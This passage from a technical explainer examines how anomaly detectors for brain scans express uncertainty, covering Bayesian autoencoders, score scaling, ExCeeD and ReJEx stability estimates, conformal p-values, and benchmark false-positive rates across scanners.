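The last step treats each autoencoder's verdict as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "abnormal" with probability pₘ. The variance of one toss is pₘ(1 − pₘ), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Then

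aleatoric = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ)

epistemic = average of (pₘ − p)²

total = aleatoric + epistemic

A single autoencoder has nothing to disagree with, so its epistemic part is zero.

### Why the total hides disagreement

Here are two scans, each with probabilities from five autoencoders:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly probabilities | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 |
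| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoders at or above 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.246 | 0.126 |
| Epistemic part | 0.001 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |

The five autoencoders agree that scan 1 is borderline. On scan 2 they contradict each other, and two of them consider it ordinary. Yet the totals are identical, and the algebra shows that they have to be. Write q for the average of the squared probabilities pₘ². Multiplying out the two definitions gives

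aleatoric = p − q

epistemic = q − p²

total = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The q cancels, so the total depends only on the average probability. Disagreement therefore raises the epistemic part and lowers the aleatoric part by the same amount. Scan 2 has half the aleatoric uncertainty of scan 1, but its image is not necessarily clearer.

The Gaussian process had no such limit. Its noise variance stayed at 0.0625 while its model variance rose from 0.0025 to 0.09, so the total rose too. The limit arises because a yes-or-no verdict with probability p always has variance p(1 − p), a constraint that does not apply to a volume.

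A reject option that withholds the tool's verdict whenever total uncertainty is high therefore withholds it for exactly the scans whose average probability is close to 0.5. Two thresholds on the average would do the same, much like the "inconclusive" band that Finck and colleagues used without any Bayesian calculation. Disagreement between the models has no separate effect on the total, so any advantage over the same calculation with one autoencoder must come from a better average. Yong and Brintrup found that the total usually worked better than either part alone, so the average matters. But to show a radiologist that the models disagree, the tool must report the epistemic part separately.

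### The "probability" is a rank

The anomaly probability is only a rank among healthy scans, so the most ordinary scan, with an error in the middle of the healthy range, gets 0.5. The formulas give this scan the highest total uncertainty, and a threshold of 0.5 flags half of healthy people.

Yong and Brintrup reduce this problem with a rescaling from Kriegel and colleagues. If F(e) is the cumulative probability of an error e, and ē is the average training error, the new value is

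p′ = max{0, [F(e) − F(ē)] / [1 − F(ē)]}

Every scan with an average or lower error now gets a more sensible score of 0. If the training errors follow a bell curve, a scan with a higher error than 75% of healthy scans gets 0.5, and one with a higher error than 95% gets 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would still flag a quarter of healthy people. The choice of scale therefore determines which scans count as uncertain, and Yong and Brintrup report that it strongly affected their results.

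The p-values from normative models can be misread in the same way. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for Multi-Site Normative Modeling of Neuroimaging Data* calls the p-value of a z-score an "abnormal probability index". For the hippocampus with a z of −2.35, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. Like the p-values in El Azami and colleagues' epilepsy study, this is the expected share of healthy people with a result at least that extreme, not the patient's chance of being ill.

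Ranks also cannot distinguish between errors that are all larger than any seen in training. Suppose a healthy patient is scanned on an unfamiliar scanner, and all ten autoencoders reconstruct the noisy image worse than any training scan. Every pₘ is then 1, so both parts of the uncertainty are zero. The sizes of the autoencoders' errors may differ enormously, but converting them to ranks removes that difference. The tool would show the radiologist an anomaly with no uncertainty. The image is indeed unusual, but that does not justify certainty about the patient.

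### What the prior and the approximation decide

The training data included no one of the patient's age, so the model SD of 0.30 mL in the hippocampus example came entirely from the prior. With a prior SD of 0.15 mL, z would be −2.06 instead of −1.54, and the tool would flag the patient. The training data can't be used to determine which prior is right at that age. Xu and colleagues note that, with common kernels, the prediction also returns to the prior average far from the training data. Bayesian uncertainty is therefore least tied to evidence for patients unlike those in the training data, where clinicians would most want to rely on it.

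A doctor can discuss whether 0.30 mL is a reasonable prior for a hippocampus, but nobody knows what a particular weight in a neural network should be. Yong and Brintrup use a common default, a normal distribution around zero, with a scaling term of one ten-billionth, so the prior probably had almost no influence. They also fix the noise variance at 1 for simplicity. A noise variance that is too high makes the exact posterior too wide, because each training scan then counts as weaker evidence than it is.

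The approximations bring errors of their own. Consider dropout in a model with one weight w, which multiplies an input x. Dropout at rate r sets the output to zero with probability r and otherwise scales it up to wx/(1 − r), which keeps the average at wx. The variance is

(wx)² × r / (1 − r)

The SD is half the output at a dropout rate of 0.2 and equal to the output at 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of training scans, so once w has settled, more scans would leave the spread unchanged, though a true posterior would narrow. Real networks have many weights and behave less simply, but the developer's choice of dropout rate still affects how uncertain the tool appears.

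Ensembles avoid this problem, but their members can share the same error. If all ten autoencoders have learned to copy smooth bright patches, all ten will copy a smooth bright tumour. Because they agree, the epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero. Yong and Brintrup suggest poor sampling of the posterior as one reason some of their Bayesian versions did no better than a plain autoencoder. The label "Bayesian" on a product gives little information unless the maker also states which approximation it used and how it tested the resulting uncertainty.

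### Foreign images with a high likelihood

Some detectors compute the likelihood of the whole image instead of its reconstruction error. They use deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of the training images, and flag any image with a low likelihood. This method can fail completely, even though it seems like the most direct way to detect novelty.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow assigned a typical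 house number a likelihood about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical photograph. Variational autoencoders and a third type of model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace part of the effect to the variance of the images. Suppose every pixel in the training images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1, and the model has learned this perfectly. Foreign images have the same mean but an SD of only 0.5, so they look flat and grey. Their pixels are closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so the average log-likelihood per pixel is higher by ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Over 10,000 pixels this adds up to 3,750, a very large difference. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that a density is not a probability. The probability of getting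 a flat image is the density added up over the whole region of flat images, and that region is so small that the model would almost never generate one.

If medical images behave the same way, a blurred or low-contrast scan could look more normal than a good scan of a healthy person.

One response is to flag images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this idea on groups of 2, 10 and 25 images. The test would catch the flat grey images above. But when Glow was trained on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images overlapped so closely with those of new faces that the test could not reliably separate them. A group test might also detect a shift in 25 scans from a new scanner, but it is of limited use in a clinic, where a radiologist needs a result for each patient.

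Another reply, *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023), argues that SVHN's images of house numbers are misleading for evaluating such models because of a mismatch between distributions. Results that depend on this dataset should therefore be treated with care, but the failure also occurs without it. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

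A posterior over the weights helps only if the plausible models disagree about the foreign scan, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's approach relies on this disagreement. If every model in the posterior gives the scan a high likelihood, each one ranks it among the most ordinary healthy scans. Every pₘ in Yong and Brintrup's formulas is then close to 0, and so are both parts of the uncertainty, so the tool would pass the scan as normal with almost complete confidence.

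## Mathematical analysis: adding uncertainty without Bayesian inference

A developer can also convert an existing detector's score into a more informative number without changing the detector. The conversion needs only the scores, so it works for isolation forests, one-class SVMs and autoencoders. It can put the score on a scale from 0 to 1, estimate how easily the classification would change, or measure how rare such a score is among healthy scans.

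These methods can give very different numbers for the same scan. Suppose a scan scores higher than 196 of 199 healthy scans, and healthy scores follow a bell curve. Score scaling gives it an "outlier probability" of about 97%. ExCeeD, a stability method, estimates that about 98% of similar training sets would lead to the same flag when it is set to flag the top 5% of scores. The scan's conformal p-value is 0.02. Each figure is correct by its own definition, but none is the probability that the patient is ill.

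### Putting scores on a scale from 0 to 1

Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, wanted to make the scores of different detectors comparable. Their Gaussian scaling fits a bell curve to a set of scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converts each score s to

max{0, erf[(s − μ) / (σ√2)]}

The error function, erf, rises smoothly towards 1. A score one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.68, and a score two standard deviations above becomes 0.95. Every score at or below the mean becomes 0. Yong and Brintrup rescaled their anomaly probabilities with a method taken from this work.

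Scaling doesn't change which of two scans ranks higher (though it can create ties at 0), so Kriegel and colleagues evaluated it with an error cost, which is high when normal examples get high probabilities or anomalies get low ones. Assigning 50% to every example gives an error cost of 50%. On a breast cancer dataset, one common detector had an error cost of 29.8% with simple linear scaling and 14.1% with Gaussian scaling. For another detector, on handwritten digits, Gaussian scaling raised the error cost from 53.7% to 58.0%. That detector ranked the anomalies poorly, so a sharper contrast between high and low scores probably increased the penalty for its mistakes.

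Kriegel and colleagues say the results are not perfectly calibrated and that they wanted scores that are easier to interpret. They also note that calibration alone is a weak test when anomalies are rare, because a detector that always outputs zero is almost perfectly calibrated.

Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* that a few extreme scores can distort the scaling by raising both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the probabilities of other outliers too low. They recommend estimates that extreme values hardly affect, such as the median for the centre and the median distance from it for the spread.

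Suppose a hospital fits the scaling to ten scans. Nine are healthy and score 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The tenth shows a large haemorrhage and scores 40.

| Score | Ordinary scaling | Robust scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (typical healthy scan) | 0 | 0 |
| 12 (highest healthy scan) | 0 | 0.82 |
| 15 (new scan with a faint lesion) | 0.17 | above 0.99 |
| 40 (haemorrhage) | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

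Ordinary scaling would also give the faint lesion more than 0.99 if the haemorrhage were not in the batch, so one patient's result depends on who else was scanned. Robust scaling prevents this, but gives a healthy person 0.82.

Röchner and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 231 sets of scores, from 11 detectors on 21 datasets. Every robust version improved the Brier score for outliers, which measures how far their probabilities fall short of 1, but calibration for outliers got worse. When they weighted outliers and normal examples equally, and did the same for several aspects of quality, the best version combined the ordinary mean with a robust measure of spread.

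If the developer fits the scaling only to healthy scans, few extreme scores distort it. The scaled score then describes how far a scan's score lies above the healthy average, assuming a bell curve. A radiologist could use it to compare two detectors with different scales, but it isn't a probability of disease.

### Probabilities that need labelled disease

Platt scaling does estimate the probability of disease, using scans that experts have labelled as normal or abnormal. It fits the curve

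P(abnormal | s) = 1 / [1 + exp(αs + β)]

by choosing the α and β that best match the labels. With α = −0.05 and β = 4, a score of 40 becomes 12%, 80 becomes 50% and 120 becomes 88%.

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of an S-shaped curve and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If four score bands hold equal numbers of scans and the shares of abnormal scans, from the lowest band to the highest, are 2%, 6%, 4% and 30%, it merges the two middle bands and gives both 5%. This is more flexible, but it needs more labelled scans because it estimates each step from the data.

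The labelled scans also have to match the hospital's patients. Suppose half of the labelled scans were abnormal, and the tool gives a new scan an 80% probability of being abnormal, or odds of 4 to 1. In hospital A, where 2% of scans are abnormal, the correct odds are 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 8%. In hospital B, where 20% are abnormal, the correct probability for the same score is 50%. This correction assumes that only the prevalence differs, so it fails if hospital B also sees a different mix of diseases or if its scanner changes the scores.

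If the curve is fitted to suitable labelled scans, a radiologist could read the result as a calibrated probability of disease, but many developers lack such scans. *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2020) describes the usual workaround of fitting the curve so that the share of examples above 50% equals the contamination factor, which is a guess about how common anomalies are. That guess then determines the probabilities.

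### Would another training set give the same verdict?

ExCeeD, a method by Perini and colleagues that needs no labels, estimates how often a detector's decision would stay the same if the developer had drawn a different training set from the same population.

The method starts with the training frequency, the share of the n training scores that are no higher than the new scan's score. If t training scores are no higher, ExCeeD estimates the chance that another score from the population would be no higher as

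p̂ = (1 + t) / (2 + n)

This estimate uses a little Bayesian inference, because it is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. But the posterior covers only this one probability, whereas a Bayesian autoencoder has a posterior over all its weights.

With a contamination factor γ, the detector flags the scan if at least n(1 − γ) + 1 of the training scores are no higher. The chance that a new training set of the same size would lead to a flag is therefore

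P(flag) = Σ C(n, i) p̂ⁱ (1 − p̂)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from n(1 − γ) + 1 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n scores. For a contamination factor of 0.1, the results are:

| Training scans | Training frequency | Flagged now? | Chance of a flag with another training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | No | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | No | 0.353 |
| 100 | 0.92 | Yes | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | Yes | 0.98 |
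| 100 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.994 |

The detector doesn't flag the scan at 0.90, and it would make the same decision with 64.7% of other training sets. At 0.97 the flag is very stable. Unlike the raw scores, the result also depends on the size of the training set, as the two rows for 0.92 show.

The formula varies the threshold but keeps the scoring rule fixed, so it does not account for changes like the one in the ventricle example, where replacing one volunteer altered the score. Ensembles, used as approximate Bayesian inference, can capture such changes because they retrain the detector.

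Perini and colleagues checked whether this shortcut matters by retraining detectors on 1,000 random subsets of each training set. They used isolation forests, one-class SVMs and a nearest-neighbour detector on 21 datasets, which makes 63 comparisons. ExCeeD's average squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.027 for a baseline that treated every verdict as completely stable. It beat that baseline in 52 of the 63 comparisons. The small difference in average error suggests that most verdicts were stable anyway, so the benefit is limited to scans near the threshold. (Yong and Brintrup also tested ExCeeD, against their Bayesian autoencoders.)

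Platt scaling had an error of 0.239 in the same test. This doesn't make it a bad method, because it estimates the probability that a scan is abnormal, while the test measures how much the detector's verdict depends on its training set. A scan can have a 50% chance of being abnormal and still get the same verdict whichever training set the detector uses.

If a detector is trained only on normal scans and the developer sets the contamination factor to zero, ExCeeD gives even extreme scans a low chance of being flagged. The threshold is then the highest training score, and the chance of a flag becomes p̂ⁿ. For a scan that outscores all 100 training scans, this is (101/102)¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Perini and colleagues prove that it approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as the training set grows. The formula uses only ranks, so even a misfiled knee scan with an enormous score would have a 37% chance of a flag. A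 developer can avoid this by treating the contamination factor as the chosen false-flag rate, for example 5%.

### Withholding unstable verdicts

Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, turned ExCeeD into a reject option called ReJEx. It calculates a margin,

M = |2 × P(flag) − 1|

which is 0 when a flag is as likely as not and 1 when every training set would give the same verdict. ReJEx withholds the verdict if M is at most 1 − 2e⁻ᵀ. The developer chooses T once, so setting the cutoff takes no labelled scans.

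Perini and Davis set T to 32 in their experiments, so the tool gives a verdict only if fewer than about one in 79 trillion training sets would produce the opposite verdict. The choice of T matters a great deal for small training sets, although they say it has little impact. With 100 training scans and a contamination factor of 0.1, the tool would withhold its verdict on about 44% of scans, including every scan the detector would otherwise flag. With T = 4, the lowest value their proof allows, it would withhold its verdict on about 13%. With 1,000 training scans and T = 32, it would do so on about 14%, including more than half of the scans the detector would otherwise flag.

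The chance of a flag rises with the score, so ReJEx always gives no verdict on scores in a band around the threshold. Finck and colleagues' "inconclusive" label worked the same way, and both have the same weakness on scans from unfamiliar scanners. ReJEx has the advantage that a formula sets the width of the band, which narrows as training data accumulate.

Perini and Davis prove two bounds, the first of which limits the share of verdicts the tool withholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share is no more than the width of the band, measured in training frequency, plus 2√[ln(2/δ) / 2n]. With n = 1,000 training scans and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9 percentage points. A hospital could use this bound to plan how many scans its radiologists will have to read without the tool's verdict.

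The other bound limits the expected cost per scan. If A is the share of scans the tool passes as normal, R the share it withholds and F the share it flags, then

cost ≤ min{γ, A} × cost of a miss + F × cost of a false flag + R × cost of withholding

This guarantee is weak because its first term allows for the detector missing every anomaly and its second allows for every flag being false. In the example with 1,000 training scans, a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.1 for each withheld verdict, the bound is about 0.16 per scan. If 10% of scans are abnormal, a tool that labeled every scan normal would have an average penalty of only 0.10.

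The experimental results are more encouraging. Perini and Davis tested 12 detectors on 34 datasets from fields including healthcare and finance. With the same error costs and a withholding cost equal to the contamination factor, ReJEx cut the average cost by 19% compared with never withholding a verdict. It had the lowest cost for 9 of the 12 detectors. They also compared it with an "oracle" that used the true labels to choose the best cutoff. ReJEx withheld 12.9% of verdicts and the oracle withheld 11.4%, but ReJEx's cost was only 0.6% higher than the oracle's. In about 5% of experiments, withholding verdicts increased the cost of a detector that was already accurate.

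These costs suit medicine poorly, because missing a brain haemorrhage is much worse than a false flag. Perini and Davis also tried raising the cost of a miss tenfold, and ReJEx still had the lowest average cost for 11 detectors among methods that need no labels. However, they acknowledge that ReJEx can't account for some anomalies being worse to miss than others.

### Stable but wrong

The main objection to both methods is that a stable verdict can be wrong every time, as when a detector misses every faint lesion. In the earlier example, a faint lesion barely changed the autoencoder's score, so the score stayed within the healthy range. If that score is in the middle of the range, its training frequency is 0.50 and almost no training set would lead to a flag. ExCeeD would then report nearly 100% confidence that the scan is normal, and ReJEx would not withhold the verdict.

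Perini and Davis argue that confidence in the usual sense, the chance that a verdict is correct, requires labels, so only stability can be measured without them. That is a fair defence of the method, but hospitals should not display the result as "98% confident", because a radiologist would take this to mean that the tool is right 98% of the time. A more accurate label for an unstable verdict would be "borderline score: a different training set could have reversed this result". A verdict without that label could still be wrong.

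### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods give a guarantee about false flags that doesn't depend on the detector's quality. Laxhammar and Falkman (2015) used them to flag individual anomalies, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to testing many examples at once.

The developer trains the detector on some of the normal scans and holds out the other n. The detector then scores the held-out scans and the new scan. The p-value is

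p = (1 + number of held-out normal scans that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 199 held-out scans, 3 of which score at least as high as the new one, p = 4/200 = 0.02.

If a hospital flags every scan with p ≤ 0.05, it wrongly flags at most 5% of normal scans on average. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new normal scan and the held-out scans were equally likely to arrive in any order.

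1. Put the new normal scan together with the 199 held-out scans. For each of the 200, count how many of the 200, including itself, score at least as high.
2. At most 10 scans can have a count of 10 or less. If 11 did, the lowest-scoring of them would have at least 11 scans scoring as high as itself, counting itself, which is a contradiction.
3. The new scan's p-value is its count divided by 200, so p ≤ 0.05 means a count of 10 or less.
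4. By exchangeability, the new scan is equally likely to be any of the 200. The chance that it is one of those 10 or fewer is at most 10/200, or 5%.

The same argument works for any number of held-out scans and any cutoff. It also works for any type of detector, as long as the developer trains the detector before scoring the held-out scans.

The guarantee also applies only to normal scans. A detector that gave every scan a random score would satisfy it, flagging 5% of normal scans and 5% of abnormal ones. A low false-flag rate therefore doesn't limit how many lesions the detector misses. Like the p-values from normative models, a conformal p-value isn't the patient's chance of being healthy.

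A radiologist can interpret p = 0.02 to mean that about 2% of comparable normal scans would receive a novelty score at least this high. This percentage is itself an estimate. With 3 of 199 held-out scans scoring at least as high, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

### The guarantee for one hospital

The 5% limit is an average over all the sets of held-out scans that a hospital might have collected. A hospital has only one set, and its own false-flag rate may be higher. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of this rate, which is Beta(10, 190) for 199 held-out scans and a cutoff of 0.05. In that case, 90% of hospitals would have rates between about 2.7% and 7.7%, and nearly half would exceed 5%. With 1,999 held-out scans, the range narrows to 4.2% to 5.8%.

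Bates and colleagues also provide a correction that raises the p-values so that the limit holds for a chosen share of hospitals, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out scans, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. This stronger guarantee could be useful to a regulator because it applies to most individual hospitals, but the correction makes the tool detect fewer anomalies.

Correcting the p-values greatly reduced detection in the dataset closest to radiology, which describes each mammography example with six numbers. Bates and colleagues used an isolation forest and allowed an average of 20% of flags to be false. The tool found 17.6% of the anomalies with ordinary p-values and 5.9% with corrected ones. On a space shuttle dataset, it found 98% with either kind, so the reduction depends on how clearly the detector separates anomalies from normal examples.

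With n held-out normal scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A hospital with only 18 such scans could get no p-value below 0.053, so a cutoff of 0.05 would never flag anything. To save data, developers can train the detector repeatedly, leaving out different normal scans each time, as El Azami and colleagues did to set the threshold for their epilepsy detector. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) reports experiments in which such methods generally outperformed a single split and showed no systematic excess of false alarms. These methods have weaker theoretical support than a single split.

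### How many of the flags are false?

Radiologists usually care more about the share of flags that are false than about the share of normal scans flagged. Conformal p-values can help estimate the share of false flags without any labelled abnormal scans. If a hospital flags every scan with p ≤ 0.05, it should expect at most 50 false flags per 1,000 scans. In the example from the first section, hospital A flagged 65 scans and hospital B flagged 200, so up to 77% of A's flags (50 of 65) and 25% of B's (50 of 200) are false. The true shares were 75% and 20%. The hospital's own unlabelled scans provide the missing information about disease, since any flags beyond the expected 50 must be mostly abnormal scans.

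The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses this comparison to choose the cutoff. To keep the average share of flags that are false at or below α in a batch of m scans, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k scans with the smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same held-out scans, which could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds on average. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) demonstrates the procedure with an isolation forest on the shuttle data. With the limit set at 20%, the detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

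Hospital A would have much more difficulty. With 199 held-out scans, no p-value can be below 0.005. For a limit of 10% in a batch of 1,000 scans, the procedure could not flag any scan unless at least 50 reached this minimum. Even if all 20 abnormal scans reached it, only about five normal ones would do so by chance, so the procedure would almost never flag a scan. It would still satisfy the guarantee, because it would make almost no false flags.

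*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) calculates how sharply this can restrict detection. With 1,000 held-out scans, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, a perfect detector would find all the anomalies in a batch containing ten, but on average only 3.1% of them in a batch containing five. More held-out scans would raise that share. In other simulations, detectors with the same AUC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found, because only their performance at very low false-flag rates mattered.

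The procedure also fits some clinical work badly. A patient with a suspected haemorrhage can't wait for a batch of 1,000 scans. Some versions handle scans as they arrive, one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that the other cases in a batch can change the verdict on a scan even when its score and p-value stay the same. A radiologist might accept this for a weekly audit of old scans, but it would be hard to explain to a patient.

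### Age groups, weights and new scanners

An overall false-flag rate of 5% can hide large differences between patients. If a tool flags 2.5% of normal scans from younger people and 15% of those from older people, and younger people account for 80% of normal scans, the overall rate is exactly 5%. Age could easily have this effect on Lee and colleagues' brain CT detector.

Comparing each patient only with held-out scans from the same group solves this problem. The proof then applies within each group, so the 5% limit holds for older people separately, but each group needs enough scans of its own. If a hospital divides 199 held-out scans between four age groups and five scanners, each combination has about ten, too few to flag anyone at 0.05.

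Weighting is an alternative when a new hospital has the same kinds of patients in different proportions. Each held-out scan gets a weight equal to how much more common its type is at the new hospital. If w is the new scan's weight and wᵢ the weight of held-out scan i, then

weighted p = (w + sum of wᵢ for held-out scans that score at least as high) / (w + sum of all wᵢ)

Suppose a developer held out scans from 160 younger and 40 older people, but 60% of the new hospital's patients are older. Each younger person's scan gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older person's gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. A new scan arrives from an older patient, and 8 of the older people's held-out scans and 2 of the younger people's score at least as high. The ordinary p-value is 11/201, or 0.055, which is nearly low enough to flag the scan. The weighted p-value is 28/203, or 0.14, which is unremarkable.

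Weighting assumes that a healthy 75-year-old's scan looks the same at both hospitals. The developer also usually has to estimate the weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. Weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value for the older patient from 0.005 to 0.015. Hennhöfer and Preisach add that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't automatically hold for weighted p-values, which need a modified procedure.

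Neither remedy works if a new scanner changes the appearance of every scan and the hospital has no normal scans from it. Suppose healthy scores follow a bell curve and the new scanner raises them all by one standard deviation. The tool would flag about 26% of healthy people instead of 5%, and would still print p-values of 0.02 next to many of them. If the scanner lowered the scores by the same amount, the tool would flag only 0.4% of healthy people but would miss more lesions.

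The p-values can at least reveal such a change over time. Among normal scans, about 5% should fall at or below 0.05 and about half at or below 0.5, so a persistent departure from this pattern means something has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe conformal martingales, which monitor a stream of p-values for such changes. An outbreak of disease could set off the same alarm as a new scanner. To tell them apart, someone has to examine scans from the new machine and confirm which are normal. The scans confirmed as normal can then serve as the new held-out set.

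## Benchmarks on scans: whether one threshold holds across hospitals and patients

The example in which a new scanner raised the false-flag rate from 5% to 26% assumed the size of the shift in scores. Benchmarks on real scans measure such shifts. In the largest benchmark, one detector was applied at the same threshold to two groups of healthy people, and the share of healthy tissue it marked as abnormal was more than fifty times higher in one group than in the other.

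Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained eight detectors on 2,976 T1-weighted and 2,972 T2-weighted MRI scans (two common settings that show tissues with different contrast) of healthy people aged 6 to 89. They then tested the detectors on 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans from healthy people and from patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities (small bright spots that become more common with age).

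Four of the detectors rebuild the scan and compare the result with the original. One of them, Disyre, learns to repair healthy scans that have been artificially damaged. Another, ANDi, is Frotscher's own. The other four detectors use a network trained on everyday photographs to extract features from the scan, then compare those features. PatchCore, for example, measures how much each patch of a scan differs from the most similar patch in a stored collection of healthy ones.

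### How well the marks match the lesions

Each detector gives every voxel an anomaly score, and the threshold turns these scores into a marked region. The Dice score measures how well that region overlaps with the lesion that experts outlined:

Dice = 2 × (volume in both) / (marked volume + lesion volume)

A Dice score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. If a tool marks all of a 10 mL tumour plus 1 mL of healthy tissue, its Dice score is 20/21, or 0.95. If it marks all of a 0.4 mL lesion plus 1 mL of healthy tissue, the score falls to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44.

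Frotscher and colleagues report Dice scores from about 0.03 to 0.65. Disyre had the best result, 0.65 for tumours on T2 scans. For tumours on T1 scans it reached only about 0.27, and another detector, FAE, scored highest with 0.44. No detector scored much above 0.2 for multiple sclerosis or 0.13 for white matter hyperintensities.

These scores depend on the threshold, and many studies choose the one that gives the highest Dice score on the test scans themselves. A hospital cannot do this for a new patient, because it requires an expert's outline of the lesion the tool is supposed to find. Frotscher and colleagues calculated their results this way and also with thresholds they had fixed beforehand on 92 validation scans:

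| Detector and task | Dice, threshold chosen on the test scans | Dice, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disyre, tumours (T2) | 0.646 | 0.645 |
| ANDi, tumours (T2) | 0.453 | 0.425 |
| Disyre, multiple sclerosis (T2) | 0.205 | 0.172 |
| PatchCore, white matter hyperintensities (T1) | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| PatchCore, multiple sclerosis (T2) | 0.058 | 0.015 |

For large tumours the choice made little difference. For multiple sclerosis, PatchCore lost about three quarters of a score that was already very low.

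Even the fixed thresholds had an advantage they would lack at a new hospital, because the validation scans were a random tenth of the same patient collections that supplied the test scans. The two sets therefore contained the same diseases and came mostly from the same scanners. The gap in the table is probably smaller than it would be at a new hospital.

### How other studies chose their thresholds

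The March 2026 version of *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* reviews 33 studies of detectors that learn to generate healthy brain images. Dice scores generally ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, and AUCs for single voxels from 0.58 to 0.97. Disease type affected the results more than model type. For tumours, individual Dice scores ran from 0.30 to 0.85, and for multiple sclerosis from 0.06 to 0.61. Supervised models now routinely exceed 0.90 on the standard tumour benchmark.

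Of the 28 studies that reported a Dice score, ten used the threshold that gave the best result on the test set. Another ten used a validation set to choose it, and eight used a fixed value or a formula. Choosing the threshold on the test set became more common after 2022, so some of the apparent progress since then may come from how the threshold was chosen.

The best result in the review, 0.85 for tumours, was measured under favourable conditions. Beizaee and colleagues chose the threshold on the test set and took their healthy training images from the same tumour collection as their test images. Frotscher and colleagues object to training on tumour-free slices of a diseased brain, because a tumour can affect the rest of the brain too. Using one collection also meant that the detector was never tested on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, so the result doesn't show whether the threshold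 would work in one.

Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, which covers all thresholds. When calculated over single voxels, the AUC can make a model look far better than its marks on the screen would. One model in the review had an AUC of 0.90 for strokes but an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.19, which means that, averaged over thresholds, fewer than one in five of the voxels it marked belonged to a stroke.

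### One threshold, three groups of healthy people

The Dice score cannot measure false alarms in healthy people, who have no lesion to overlap with. Frotscher and colleagues therefore applied the fixed thresholds to T1 scans from three healthy groups and measured the share of voxels that each detector wrongly marked. One group of 92 people had been scanned under conditions similar to those in the training data. The other two groups came from other sites, with 105 people scanned on 3-tesla scanners and 139 on older scanners with a weaker, 1.5-tesla magnetic field.

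| Detector | Familiar conditions | Other sites, 3 tesla | Other sites, 1.5 tesla | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% | 5 |
| PatchCore | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.84% | 58 |
| ANDi | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% | 1.5 |
| FAE | 0.22% | 1.23% | 1.44% | 6 |
| UniAD | 0.66% | 1.01% | 1.12% | 1.7 |
| Reverse Distillation | 1.29% | 3.16% | 7.95% | 6 |
| IterMask | 1.71% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 9 |
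| RIAD | 8.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 1.5 |

These are shares of voxels, not of patients. In a brain of 1.3 million 1 mm³ voxels, PatchCore's 0.03% is about 400 voxels, or 0.4 mL, the size of a pea. Its 1.84% is about 24 mL, almost five teaspoons of healthy tissue. If a hospital flagged any scan with more than 1 mL of marked tissue, the rule might work well for the first group of people but could flag a large share of healthy patients in the third.

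ANDi, UniAD and RIAD had the most stable false-positive rates, but RIAD marked at least 8% of the healthy brain in every group. Disyre's rate varied fivefold but never exceeded 0.2%, so it would still be a better choice than RIAD.

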